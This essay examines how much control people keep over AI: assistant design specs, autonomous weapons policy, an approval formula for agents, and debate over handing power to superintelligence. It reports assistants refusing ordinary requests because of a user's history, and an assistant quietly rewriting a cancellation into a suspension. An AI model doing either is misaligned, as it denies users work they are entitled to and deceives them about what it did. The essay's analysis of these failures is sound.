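Companies that make chat assistants have published documents on how they want the models to treat users' choices. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced on 29 October 2026 that it had reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model should also avoid telling people what it predicts they want to hear.

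A chain of command settles conflicts between instructions. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), has five levels of authority:

1. Root rules, which nobody can override
2. System rules, which OpenAI sets and can vary between products
3. Instructions from developers who build on the model
4. Instructions from users
5. Guidelines, which give way even to hints from the context

OpenAI says it puts as many instructions as possible in the last group to avoid being paternalistic. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the order is essentially the same in the new version. A user therefore has a lot of say over the model's style but much less over a developer's rules, even though she types every message. In a customer service chatbot or a companion app, she may not even see those rules, and the developer's goals may conflict with hers.

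The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also covers how the model may use its memory of a user. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. An agent that pays invoices automatically should ask before paying if a supplier's bank details change. When users ask how the model used their personal context, it should answer fully and accurately.

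Anthropic published its current style of constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives and to give weight to their long-term flourishing. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. It should not influence anyone in ways that bypass their reasoning, and if it wants to hide its influence, that is a warning sign.

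The table compares the two approaches in four situations.

| Situation | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants the answer | Give it in the form she asks for, explicitly or by implication | Give it, since someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in coding |
| The user wants to learn | Support her own understanding | Help her build the skill, because relying on Claude would work against her goal |
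| The user is making a risky personal choice | Point out what she may have overlooked, but don't decide for her | Weigh her welfare against her autonomy, and generally favour autonomy if the act is legal and endangers only her |
| The user may be a minor | Apply rules that OpenAI can vary with age | Adjust to signs that she is a minor, without guessing her age from weak evidence |

The companies agree about most cases, including the woman who has decided to climb a dangerous mountain. They are more likely to differ when a user's request conflicts with an interest she hasn't mentioned. Suppose a student asks for finished answers to her maths exercises and says in passing that she has an exam on Friday. OpenAI's rules give her request more authority than anything the model infers from the exam, while Anthropic's give Claude more room to infer that she wouldn't, on reflection, endorse relying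 on it this way. In practice, both models might well give her the answers and offer to explain the method.

The case for deferring to users is weaker when they are minors, because minors are still working out what they value and may not foresee the consequences of a choice. OpenAI allows teenagers to use ChatGPT, and in December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 that put their safety first even when this conflicts with other goals. Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be adults, but teenagers may reach Claude through other companies' apps, where the model has to infer their age from clues. A mention of homework could come from a 15-year-old, a teacher or a parent, and it is disrespectful to treat an adult as a child.

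### Whether the models behave as described

A developer's written principles are weak evidence of how its models behave. Constantin notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own documents. It used each developer's models as judges, which should make the test fairly lenient, and still found compliance gaps of up to 20%. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 broke a rule about being "rationally optimistic" by making unrealistic guarantees. Newer models may do better.

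In 2025 tests, assistants showed low to moderate support for human agency overall, but results varied widely between developers and between kinds of behaviour. Claude models tended to do best, and asking clarifying questions was one of their strengths.

Not every user wants an assistant that scores high on such a test. Someone who knows her question is ambiguous may prefer the model's best guess to a clarifying question, because she can correct a wrong guess faster than she can explain herself in advance. A beginner, however, may not realise there is anything to clarify. Clarifying questions can support one person's agency but waste another's time, so a single score can't show how often an assistant should ask them.

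### The dispute over paternalism

Some researchers want assistants to do more to protect users from their own requests. Buijsman and colleagues recommend adding friction. An assistant that did this could ask the woman what she hopes will happen after she sends the message to her sister, or suggest that she write the first draft. It could encourage someone who asks it to write every text to his girlfriend to try writing one himself.

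The disempowerment study is the best evidence for this side. Some people regret messages they asked for, and their ratings at the time don't reliably predict that regret. In those cases, an assistant that always complies serves what users want in the moment at the expense of what they want for their lives.

The other side objects that she asked for a message and the assistant counselled her instead. If the assistant decides that she should want independence, it is choosing her values for her. Sharma and colleagues partly agree. They argue that people must discover their own values, and that even a well-meaning AI can disempower someone by substituting its judgment for theirs. They also acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a robust desire to defer. Calvo and colleagues' definition also supports the objection, because making someone take back control she willingly gave up can reduce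 her autonomy.

OpenAI tries to satisfy both sides. Mowshowitz quotes the new Spec's example of an angry email that the user might regret. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what she will later think as "a decision the user has already made". Formosa's imaginary robot goes further by delaying a serious command until its owner has calmed down. OpenAI's approach seems better suited to a chat assistant, which can't see the user's face and may mistake blunt writing for anger. But the phrase "when appropriate" in the Spec is vague, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases.

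Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, shows how an assistant's concern for a user can go wrong when the impression it has built up of her overrides what she is asking for now. In one public report, a user asked for one more image and called it the final attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, called the requests procrastination and refused. Another assistant refused a technical request because the user had once mentioned sleeping badly. Yang selected these cases from 118 reports, so they show that this happens but not how often.

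Yang then compared two ways of interfering in an experiment with 360 people. Some participants faced an assistant that openly resisted an instruction to cancel an arrangement. Fewer of them completed the task, but the letters they sent carried out the instruction. Other participants got a letter that only suspended the arrangement. They sent letters about as often as people normally would, and 75% sent the suspension. Eleven of those who sent it still said at the end that they wanted to cancel.

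Most of the people who sent the suspension may have come to prefer it, so the 75% doesn't measure how many the assistant misled. But the 11 had a final say over the letter and sent one that contradicted their stated decision. An evaluator who only counted completed tasks would have preferred the assistant that changed the letter. Open resistance is better for the user, because she knows the assistant disagrees and can insist or go elsewhere.

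Friction is easiest to defend when the user has asked for it. A user who tells an assistant to give him hints instead of solutions has made a decision about his own learning, and the assistant respects that decision by withholding solutions even when he gets impatient. He should be able to cancel the arrangement, though perhaps simply asking for the answer shouldn't be enough to do so.

Without such a request, a brief warning before something hard to undo seems reasonable, provided the user can dismiss it and the assistant then does the task properly. Repeating the warning would do more harm than good if people learn to ignore it, as programmers do with approval prompts. The assistant would go too far if it refused to write an ordinary message because the user would grow by writing it herself. She may have good reasons for asking that she hasn't shared, such as dyslexia or a sister who reads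 hostility into her messages.

Companies could learn more about which warnings help by asking users later. A thumbs-up right after the conversation can't show whether the woman will come to regret her message. If the company asked a week later, with her permission, she could say whether the message expressed what she thought and whether she would have welcomed a question beforehand. Her answer would still be imperfect, especially if she had never learned why her sister was silent.

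The conversation affects the sister, who had no part in it. If the assistant points out that it has heard only one side and that there could be other reasons for two weeks of silence, it protects her as well as the user. Critics of paternalism have little reason to object, because the assistant is correcting its own overconfident claim and leaving the user free to send whatever she likes.

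## Weapons and the standard of appropriate human judgment

The operator of a weapon, like the clerk who checks credit scores, holds control mainly to protect other people. These people include civilians near the target, soldiers on the operator's own side, and enemies who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, whom the laws of war forbid attacking. Control also means that somebody can answer for a wrongful death. The operator's claim to approve a strike doesn't rest on his right to run his own life, though he may care a great deal about not killing by mistake.

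### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define what level is appropriate.

The policy is looser than many people assume. The 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS. Anyone in the Pentagon who wanted to develop an autonomous weapon had to pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption.

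The Pentagon sorts weapons into three categories. The examples come from *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security analysis.

| Category | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects a target, or a specific group of targets, for the weapon to attack | Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a drone that a pilot largely steers until its final dive |
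| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches the weapon select and attack targets, and can step in | The Altius drone, as its maker Anduril markets it |
| Autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets without further help | The Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars |

The first category is close to approval, and the second is close to a veto. The same weapon can fall into either category, because the category depends on how an army uses the weapon as well as on what it can do. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each Altius attack, which would put the drone in the first category in practice.

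The US government left "appropriate" vague on purpose. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on a weapon's environment, what it is for, how it might fail and how much time there is to act. A torpedo in an empty ocean and a drone over a market can therefore need very different levels of control under the same policy.

The policy may soon change. Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in June that the president was directing the armed forces to adopt AI faster. A White House memorandum with that aim gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09. The deadline has passed, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text still seems to apply. Congress may also add limits. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel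 Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, though the panel's approval does not make them law.

### The two conditions of meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed a rival standard in 2013. The group is named after the treaty article that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. It called for "meaningful human control" over each individual attack, so a general's decision to buy a weapon or start a campaign would not be enough.

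The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), setting two conditions they call tracking and tracing.

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons for and against acting, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a lorry full of ammunition, but would call off the attack if a school bus pulled up beside it. A weapon tracks her reasons in this respect if it would also hold fire when the bus arrived. If it would strike anyway, it does not track them, even if no bus appears and the attack goes as she wished.

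The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A commander's signature on a launch order does not meet this condition if she doesn't understand the weapon.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve each shot. An operator who confirms every target without understanding how the software found it may lack meaningful control, while a commander could have meaningful control over a weapon that fires by itself within limits she set and understood. This resembles the distinction between nominal and effective control, but the account covers everyone in the chain behind a weapon, including the operator.

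The hard part is deciding which reasons are relevant. A drone could faithfully carry out a war criminal's wishes, and nobody would say that system was working well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore mean moral reasons, so somebody has to say which reasons those are. Substantive theories of autonomy face the same difficulty.

### A missile defence battery

Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its crew can approve each launch, or let it fire automatically while they watch. There is a good reason for the automatic mode. Suppose ten missiles will arrive within 30 seconds and one operator must approve each interception:

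30 / 10 = 3 seconds per missile

Drivers in the takeover experiments needed about three seconds just to touch the brake or the wheel. An operator with three seconds can press a button but can't check much first.

Under Directive 3000.09, automatic fire can be appropriate here because people exercise judgment earlier, when they decide where to put the battery, what it may shoot at and when to turn on the automatic mode. The directive also exempts supervised systems from the senior review when they defend a staffed base or ship against sudden attacks. Automatic fire would be much harder to justify next to a civilian airport during a quiet period.

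Meaningful human control can also allow automatic fire, but it focuses on whether Patriot can tell a missile from a friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both of its crew. The system had mistaken the jet for an incoming missile, and the operators accepted the classification. They would have spared the jet if they had known it was British, but the software's output did not show that.

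Tracing was doubtful too. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews were trained to trust the software. If the operators didn't know what kinds of mistakes the software made, they could hardly be held responsible for one. Responsibility would then lie with people higher up who knew about the weakness or should have known.

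Requiring approval would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew agreed with the system. Better identification of friendly aircraft might have saved it, and so might training operators to recognise likely errors. Both would also make the automatic mode safer.

### A loitering munition

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives onto it and explodes. The Harpy, a loitering munition from the early 1990s, searches for radar signals. Just Security considers it arguably an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, because no operator picks the particular radar it attacks.

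A commander could reasonably claim to exercise appropriate judgment by launching a radar-seeking drone at a stretch of desert that contains only an enemy air defence unit. She chooses the area, the time and the kind of target, and the drone finds the radar. These limits work like a cap on the refunds a software agent can pay, since both apply even if nobody is watching.

However, the drone responds only to the radar signal, so it can't detect an ambulance stopped beside the radar or a crew waving a white flag, both of which would matter to the commander. In the desert, these events may be unlikely enough that her limits on the drone make up for what it can't detect. In a town they would be too likely for that. What she knew at launch also becomes less reliable the longer the drone circles.

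Just Security describes a case where this happens quickly. A brigade sends a swarm of drones after a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The Pentagon allows semi-autonomous weapons to attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, but it's unclear whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one.

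Some rough arithmetic shows how much may have changed. If a tank can drive at 30 km/h, it could be up to 10 km away after 20 minutes, so the drones might have to search an area of

π × 10² ≈ 314 km²

After only five minutes, the area would be about 20 km². It grows with the square of the delay, so quadrupling the delay makes the area sixteen times as large. The larger area may contain villages, other units and tanks that the operator never selected. He chose one target, and that choice is a weak basis for attacking whichever tank the drones eventually find.

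The tracing condition would count against letting the swarm continue, unless the commander had foreseen that the tanks might scatter and had deliberately authorised a search of that size. Whether the directive would prohibit the swarm from continuing depends on how narrowly the Pentagon interprets "specific". One remedy is for the drones to abandon the attack once the formation breaks up or a set time runs out. This would waste some drones and let some tanks escape.

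### Whether a flexible standard excludes anything

Patriot and the Harpy are the best argument for not fixing the level of human judgment required. Requiring approval for every launch would leave a base exposed to a large missile attack, or produce approvals that mean very little. But a rule that suits missile defence would be dangerously loose for a drone searching a town for people to attack.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) makes a similar distinction based on his experience leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but not in close ground combat, where a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

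In August 2009, radio intercepts, Ramos's snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorised them to fire, but they targeted the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that AI should inform such decisions, perhaps by pointing out contradictions in the evidence, but that a person should make them.

His story could equally support the opposite conclusion, since he had elite soldiers and good information and still got it wrong. Control over weapons exists for other people's sake, so there would be a strong case for using a machine that made fewer such mistakes. Ramos denies that more data or computing power will give AI the judgment it would need, but one firefight can't establish that, and AI is improving quickly. The story is better evidence for the value of tracing. He told his commander immediately that the decision and the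 responsibility were his, and he understood the decision well enough to take responsibility for it in a meaningful way.

The main objection to the flexible standard is that if any level of judgment may be appropriate, no weapon clearly fails. The organisation that wants the weapon also decides whether it passes. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit waivers. It also notes that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations.

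Defenders of the standard can point to its review procedure. Breaking Defense (2023) describes the 2023 revision as adding ethical principles, a full-page flowchart of decisions and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits. The procedure is worth having because officials who must justify a weapon at each step may notice a problem they would otherwise miss, but it doesn't let an outsider predict which weapons they would reject.

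Whatever level of human judgment the Pentagon considers appropriate, the laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. But these rules mostly concern the attack itself, and governments disagree about how much a person must know or do before a machine carries it out.

Defenders can also reply that "meaningful" is no clearer than "appropriate", and Just Security calls the two terms equally ambiguous. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version is also incomplete, since it sets no limit on how many relevant reasons a weapon may miss before control stops being meaningful. But it does identify facts that count against a weapon, such as the Harpy's inability to notice an ambulance, which a commander has to deal with somehow.

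Governments can also combine a flexible standard with a few fixed prohibitions. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on targets, place and duration of use. These rules would allow Patriot and restrict the Harpy. A ban might rule out a future weapon that harms fewer civilians than human soldiers do. That would be a serious loss, but governments could amend the ban once they had evidence.

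Both standards are harder to apply when software proposes the targets. An operator who selects a target for a semi-autonomous missile may be choosing from a list that an AI compiled. Just Security reports that in the war in Iran, AI already automates or advises on steps before and after anyone fires a weapon. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers a Washington hearing in September on the danger that people won't keep up with AI targeting. A directive about weapon systems could treat every strike on a listed target as a human choice, even if the operator had no time to ask why a building was on the list.

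### UN talks and the Trump–Xi agreement

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade, under a treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The UN's New Agenda for Peace set 2026 as the target for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, but the year is almost over and there is no such treaty. A group of government experts was still discussing draft text in 2025, including how to define the weapons. Just Security blames disagreement over definitions for much of the delay. The group also works by consensus, so a few governments can delay an agreement.

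The US and China have made a looser commitment. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence"). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

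Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that China gave the AI talks a single line in its official account, saying that the two countries should communicate more, prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control". It didn't mention military decisions. Trump said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

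An earlier agreement was narrower but better documented. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* quotes the White House statement and reports that China's official summary echoed it.

Bessent's wording is unclear about which decisions need a human and what that human must do. Human involvement in "any" military decision would cover a single drone strike, but he also spoke of "major" actions and of not launching a major operation without a human. On the second reading, a general could order an offensive and leave every later choice of target to machines. Even on the first, "involved" might mean approving each strike, having a chance to veto it or only switching the weapon on. A commander who launches a Harpy is involved in that last sense whether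 it flies over a desert or a town.

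## Rules for deciding how much control a use calls for

The danger of killing a bystander explains why a commander should limit where a drone hunts, but not why drivers want to choose their own songs. The seven cases contain at least five reasons for keeping a person in control, and each can serve as a rule. Control should rise with:

1. the stakes and the difficulty of undoing harm
2. the person's competence relative to the machine's
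3. the user's wish to keep control
4. the interests of affected people
5. the worth of doing the thing oneself

Each rule gives a wrong answer in at least one of the cases, though most of the failures have a repair.

### Stakes and the difficulty of undoing harm

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its advisory group on the ethics of science and technology applied the first rule to AI policy as a whole. Their joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, recommends letting lower-risk applications progress faster, with stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse deployments".

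Checking an AI system's actions in advance is most useful when discovering a mistake later would do little good. If an agent files an email in the wrong folder, its user can move the message back and learn something about the agent. If it deletes the only copy of a company's accounts, noticing the mistake afterwards doesn't help her. Advance checks suit software agents well because some of their commands take effect immediately.

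The rule that a person should approve any action that can't be undone goes wrong in missile defence if it is applied to every launch. An operator with three seconds per missile can't check anything, and the Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 had accepted the software's mistake. High stakes call for a lot of care, but the last moment isn't necessarily a good time for a person to provide it.

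A better version of the rule would put the human decision at the latest step where people still have time to think. For Patriot, that is before an attack, when people set the limits on automatic fire. The European advisers' wording allows this, since they ask for testing and safeguards as well as oversight.

Including "highly autonomous" deployments is more debatable. It makes sense for a drone that circles for hours while the commander's information goes out of date, but less sense for cars. A level 4 car is more autonomous than a level 3 car but may well be safer, because it doesn't depend on a distracted person taking over.

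### Competence relative to the machine's

People who want AI to make more decisions often point to self-driving cars. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports their argument that once statistics show autonomous cars are safer than human drivers, people should logically drive far less, if at all. A driver who insists on steering when the car would do it better puts cyclists at extra risk without benefiting them.

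The automated eye test for people with diabetes fits this rule. A family doctor usually can't read retinal photographs, so requiring her approval would do little more than add a delay.

The rule fails for the pianist choosing a cancer treatment because people can compare competence only where they agree on what counts as success. They agree on that for predictions of survival, which turn out right or wrong, but the pianist and another patient could want opposite things from the same treatment and both be right. So the comparison should cover one step at a time and leave out the steps where someone chooses the goal.

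Even on the remaining steps, an average can mislead. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, for example, caught some wrong scores, probably because they had information the algorithm lacked.

The rule can also reinforce itself. Someone who hands over a task because the machine is slightly better at it then practises less, so the gap widens and the rule favours handing over more. The Polish colonoscopy study may show the start of this, although the drop of six percentage points it found has other possible explanations. If the person has to serve as a backup, designers should compare the machine's performance with what hers will be after a year without practice.

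### The user's wishes

If autonomy means governing one's own life, a user's view of what to hand over to an AI system has an authority that a designer's view lacks. Following users' wishes is also practical, because the drivers in the car survey wanted such different levels of control that a fixed level would suit few of them. Users' wishes are therefore a good guide for booking trips, playing music and most other everyday tasks that mainly concern the user.

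Users' wishes are a worse guide for chat assistants, because the assistants can shape those wishes. Some people who sent romantic messages written by Claude got exactly what they asked for and later said "it wasn't me". A wish can also come mostly from tiredness, as when a programmer approves her fiftieth command of the day.

One fix is to give more weight to a choice the user made in advance and still endorses later than to a click in the middle of a task. But in Yan's experiment, people who first set their own rules for an agent stopped less of its overreach than people who approved every action. A user's settled wishes show which decisions she wants to keep, but somebody still has to test whether she will catch mistakes in them.

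### The interests of affected people

The European advisers also want to protect human agency, and a commentary from an American non-profit, DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), raises the question of whose agency that is. It imagines a clerk in a housing office who oversees a tool that ranks applicants. She may move any name on the list, but she can't see what the ranking left out, and she has forty minutes for two hundred names:

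40 × 60 / 200 = 12 seconds per applicant

She has control in name only, and the applicants have no way to speak to her. Giving her an hour would raise the figure to 18 seconds without changing that.

A user may accept a risk to herself for convenience, but she has no right to accept one on someone else's behalf. The rule therefore fits credit scoring and weapons, where the person operating the system bears little of the harm.

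A rule that gives everyone affected by a decision a say in it goes too far, because most of what people do affects someone. If a woman asks a chat assistant to write to her sister, the message will affect the sister a great deal, but it would be absurd to let the sister approve it first. The rule needs to distinguish between having an interest in a decision and having a claim over it. The sister has an interest in receiving a kind message but no right to edit it, while a loan applicant has a claim to an accurate assessment.

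Even where such a claim exists, it is often better to give the affected people some control of their own, such as an explanation and an appeal, than to give the user more power. A prejudiced clerk with more discretion could make things worse for applicants. With an explanation and an appeal, an applicant at the housing office could report that the tool has missed her second child. Civilians under a drone can't appeal, so others have to protect them by setting limits before the launch.

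### The worth of doing the thing oneself

A strength of the fifth rule is that it still holds as AI improves, because it rests on the worth of the activity rather than on human competence. Next year's assistant will probably write a better condolence letter than this year's, but a woman whose friend has lost his father will have the same reason to write it herself. The rule often fits creative work, as with the art director who wanted AI only for the tedious parts of the job.

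Driving is a harder case. Many people value it for its own sake, but if automated cars became much safer than human drivers, people who drove on public roads for enjoyment would be putting others at greater risk. They could still drive on private tracks.

The worth of an activity is a reason to keep it available to people who value it, as long as others don't bear the risk, but not a reason to make anyone do it. Someone with dyslexia may prefer to have an AI assistant write her letters, and she is the best judge of what she loses by not writing them herself.

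Unlike the other rules, this one rarely calls for a person to approve the AI's work. If the woman only approves a finished letter, she controls what her friend receives but gets none of what she wanted from writing it. An assistant following this rule would leave the writing to her, or help only with the parts she asked about.

### A formula for when to ask

If money is all that matters, and the user bears every loss herself, the decision to ask for approval comes down to a simple comparison. An agent should ask when

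(chance of error) × (loss) × (chance that the person catches it) > cost of asking

The left side is the average loss that asking would prevent. Take two invented cases in which the agent is wrong 1% of the time, the user catches half of its errors and each question costs €0.50 of her time. The first is sending an email with €20 at stake:

0.01 × 20 × 0.5 = €0.10

The agent should not ask. The second is deleting an archive worth €5,000:

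0.01 × 5,000 × 0.5 = €25

Here it should. With these rates, the two sides are equal at a loss of €100.

The loss should include only what the user can't recover. If the archive had a backup that cost €40 to restore, asking would prevent an average loss of €0.20, and the agent could go ahead without asking. A backup can therefore replace a question, and it works even when the user isn't paying close attention.

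The catch rate also depends on how often the agent asks. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people who had already seen 50 or more prompts rejected only about 5% of the dangerous ones. At that rate, the break-even loss rises from €100 to €1,000. Suppose the agent asks about 60 emails in a day, which prevents €6 of losses and costs €30 of the user's time. If this tires her so much that her catch rate for the archive falls from 50% to 20%, it adds another

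0.01 × 5,000 × 0.3 = €15

to the expected losses. The cost of a question includes the damage it does to her attention for the next one.

The formula also assumes that the user never stops an action that was right. At a 1% error rate, 99 of every 100 questions concern correct actions. If she wrongly refuses one in a hundred of those emails and loses €20 each time, the average loss per question is

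0.99 × 0.01 × 20 ≈ €0.20

which is more than the €0.10 that asking prevents. Approval would then do harm even if her time were free. The archive is different, because wrongly refusing to delete it costs only some storage space.

Two omissions are more serious. One is whose losses to count. Suppose a recruiter's agent wrongly rejects an applicant, which costs the applicant €5,000 and the recruiter nothing. If the recruiter counts only her own losses, the expected loss is zero and the agent never asks her. If she counts everyone's, it is €25 and the agent does ask. But for a job where a wrong rejection would cost the applicant €90, the expected loss is only €0.45, so the agent doesn't ask, and the applicant carries the risk to save the recruiter half a euro of her time. She could reasonably take that risk with her own money, but the applicant never agreed to it.

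The other omission is the value of choosing. When software ranks treatments correctly by survival, there is no error for the pianist to catch, so the left side of the formula is zero. The reason to ask her is that the choice is hers. One could add a term for this:

(chance of error) × (loss) × (chance of catching it) + (value of choosing) > cost of asking

But then the answer depends almost entirely on a number that nobody knows how to measure.

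### An upper limit on delegation

If an AI is so much more capable than people that nobody can tell whether its decisions are wrong, the chance of catching an error is zero. The left side of the formula is then zero too, however large the loss, so under the formula, people should not be asked to approve the decisions. Their approval would indeed be useless, but that is a bad reason to let the system go ahead. The problem may call for a different kind of limit, on which decisions people may hand over or on which systems companies may build.

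A dispute over such limits became public in November 2026. On 25 November, Mills reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far surpasses human intelligence. Supporters of this view apply the rule about competence to its fullest extent. They think that if AI had clearly proved better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, keeping those decisions in human hands would be irrational and perhaps wrong.

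Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But Amodei expects people to want to keep control in many other cases, even where the AI would make better decisions.

Executives at other companies objected to the idea of a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with handing society over to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, had described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He explains in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) that the consensus is a shared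 intuition that this is inevitable, not an agreement that it is good.

Teslo (2026) makes the fuller case against a handover in *Handing over humanity*. She argues that even under a benevolent AI, it is hard to see what democracy would mean or when most of humanity would have consented. She also finds hardly any satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another. This concern extends the fifth rule from one person's letter to a whole society.

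Teslo quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who takes the opposing view. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning roughly that it shared the right values, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that an AI was fully aligned. If they could, her objection about consent would still stand, but someone who expected extinction otherwise might reasonably give it less weight.

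Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task. He called handing over governance "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He argued that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination.

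*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CEO has a "mixed" view of AI autonomy in tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He says more autonomy is clearly desirable in many such cases and will save many lives. But he would consider slowing or stopping some deployments to protect jobs, and limiting how autonomously AI builds its successors. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products. Axios stood by its report.

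Commentators disagree about how to read Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, considers the Axios framing uncharitable and Amodei's reply consistent with his public record. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

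Amodei's distinction is useful. When an AI designs a cancer drug, people have set the goal, and a regulator can still reject the drug. An AI that governed would set goals for everyone, and perhaps nobody would have the power to refuse them. Such an AI would break Floridi and Cowls's condition that people must be able to take back the decisions they delegate.

A system that only performs tasks can still end up governing. Ranking one list of housing applicants is a task. But if every housing office in a country used the same system and no clerk had time to question it, that system would largely decide who lived where, although nobody had voted to let it govern. Amodei's own 2024 essay, as Mills describes it, includes a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on a basis derived from human values. This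 case is borderline because each payment would be a task, but deciding what to reward looks a lot like governing.

Whether people can still change the goal and take the job back is a more practical test than the size of the task. They must be able to do both in practice. A parliament that could legally switch off an AI housing system would have only nominal control if it no longer employed anyone who knew how to allocate a flat.

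On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to require safeguards before each step up in capability. In the formula, these limits would keep the chance of catching an error from falling to zero.

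Amodei worries about AI building its successors for a similar reason. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his concern that capabilities could then advance faster than people can control or adapt to them. Castro suggests that the executives may be closer to each other in practice than their rhetoric implies, and they do seem to be on this point.

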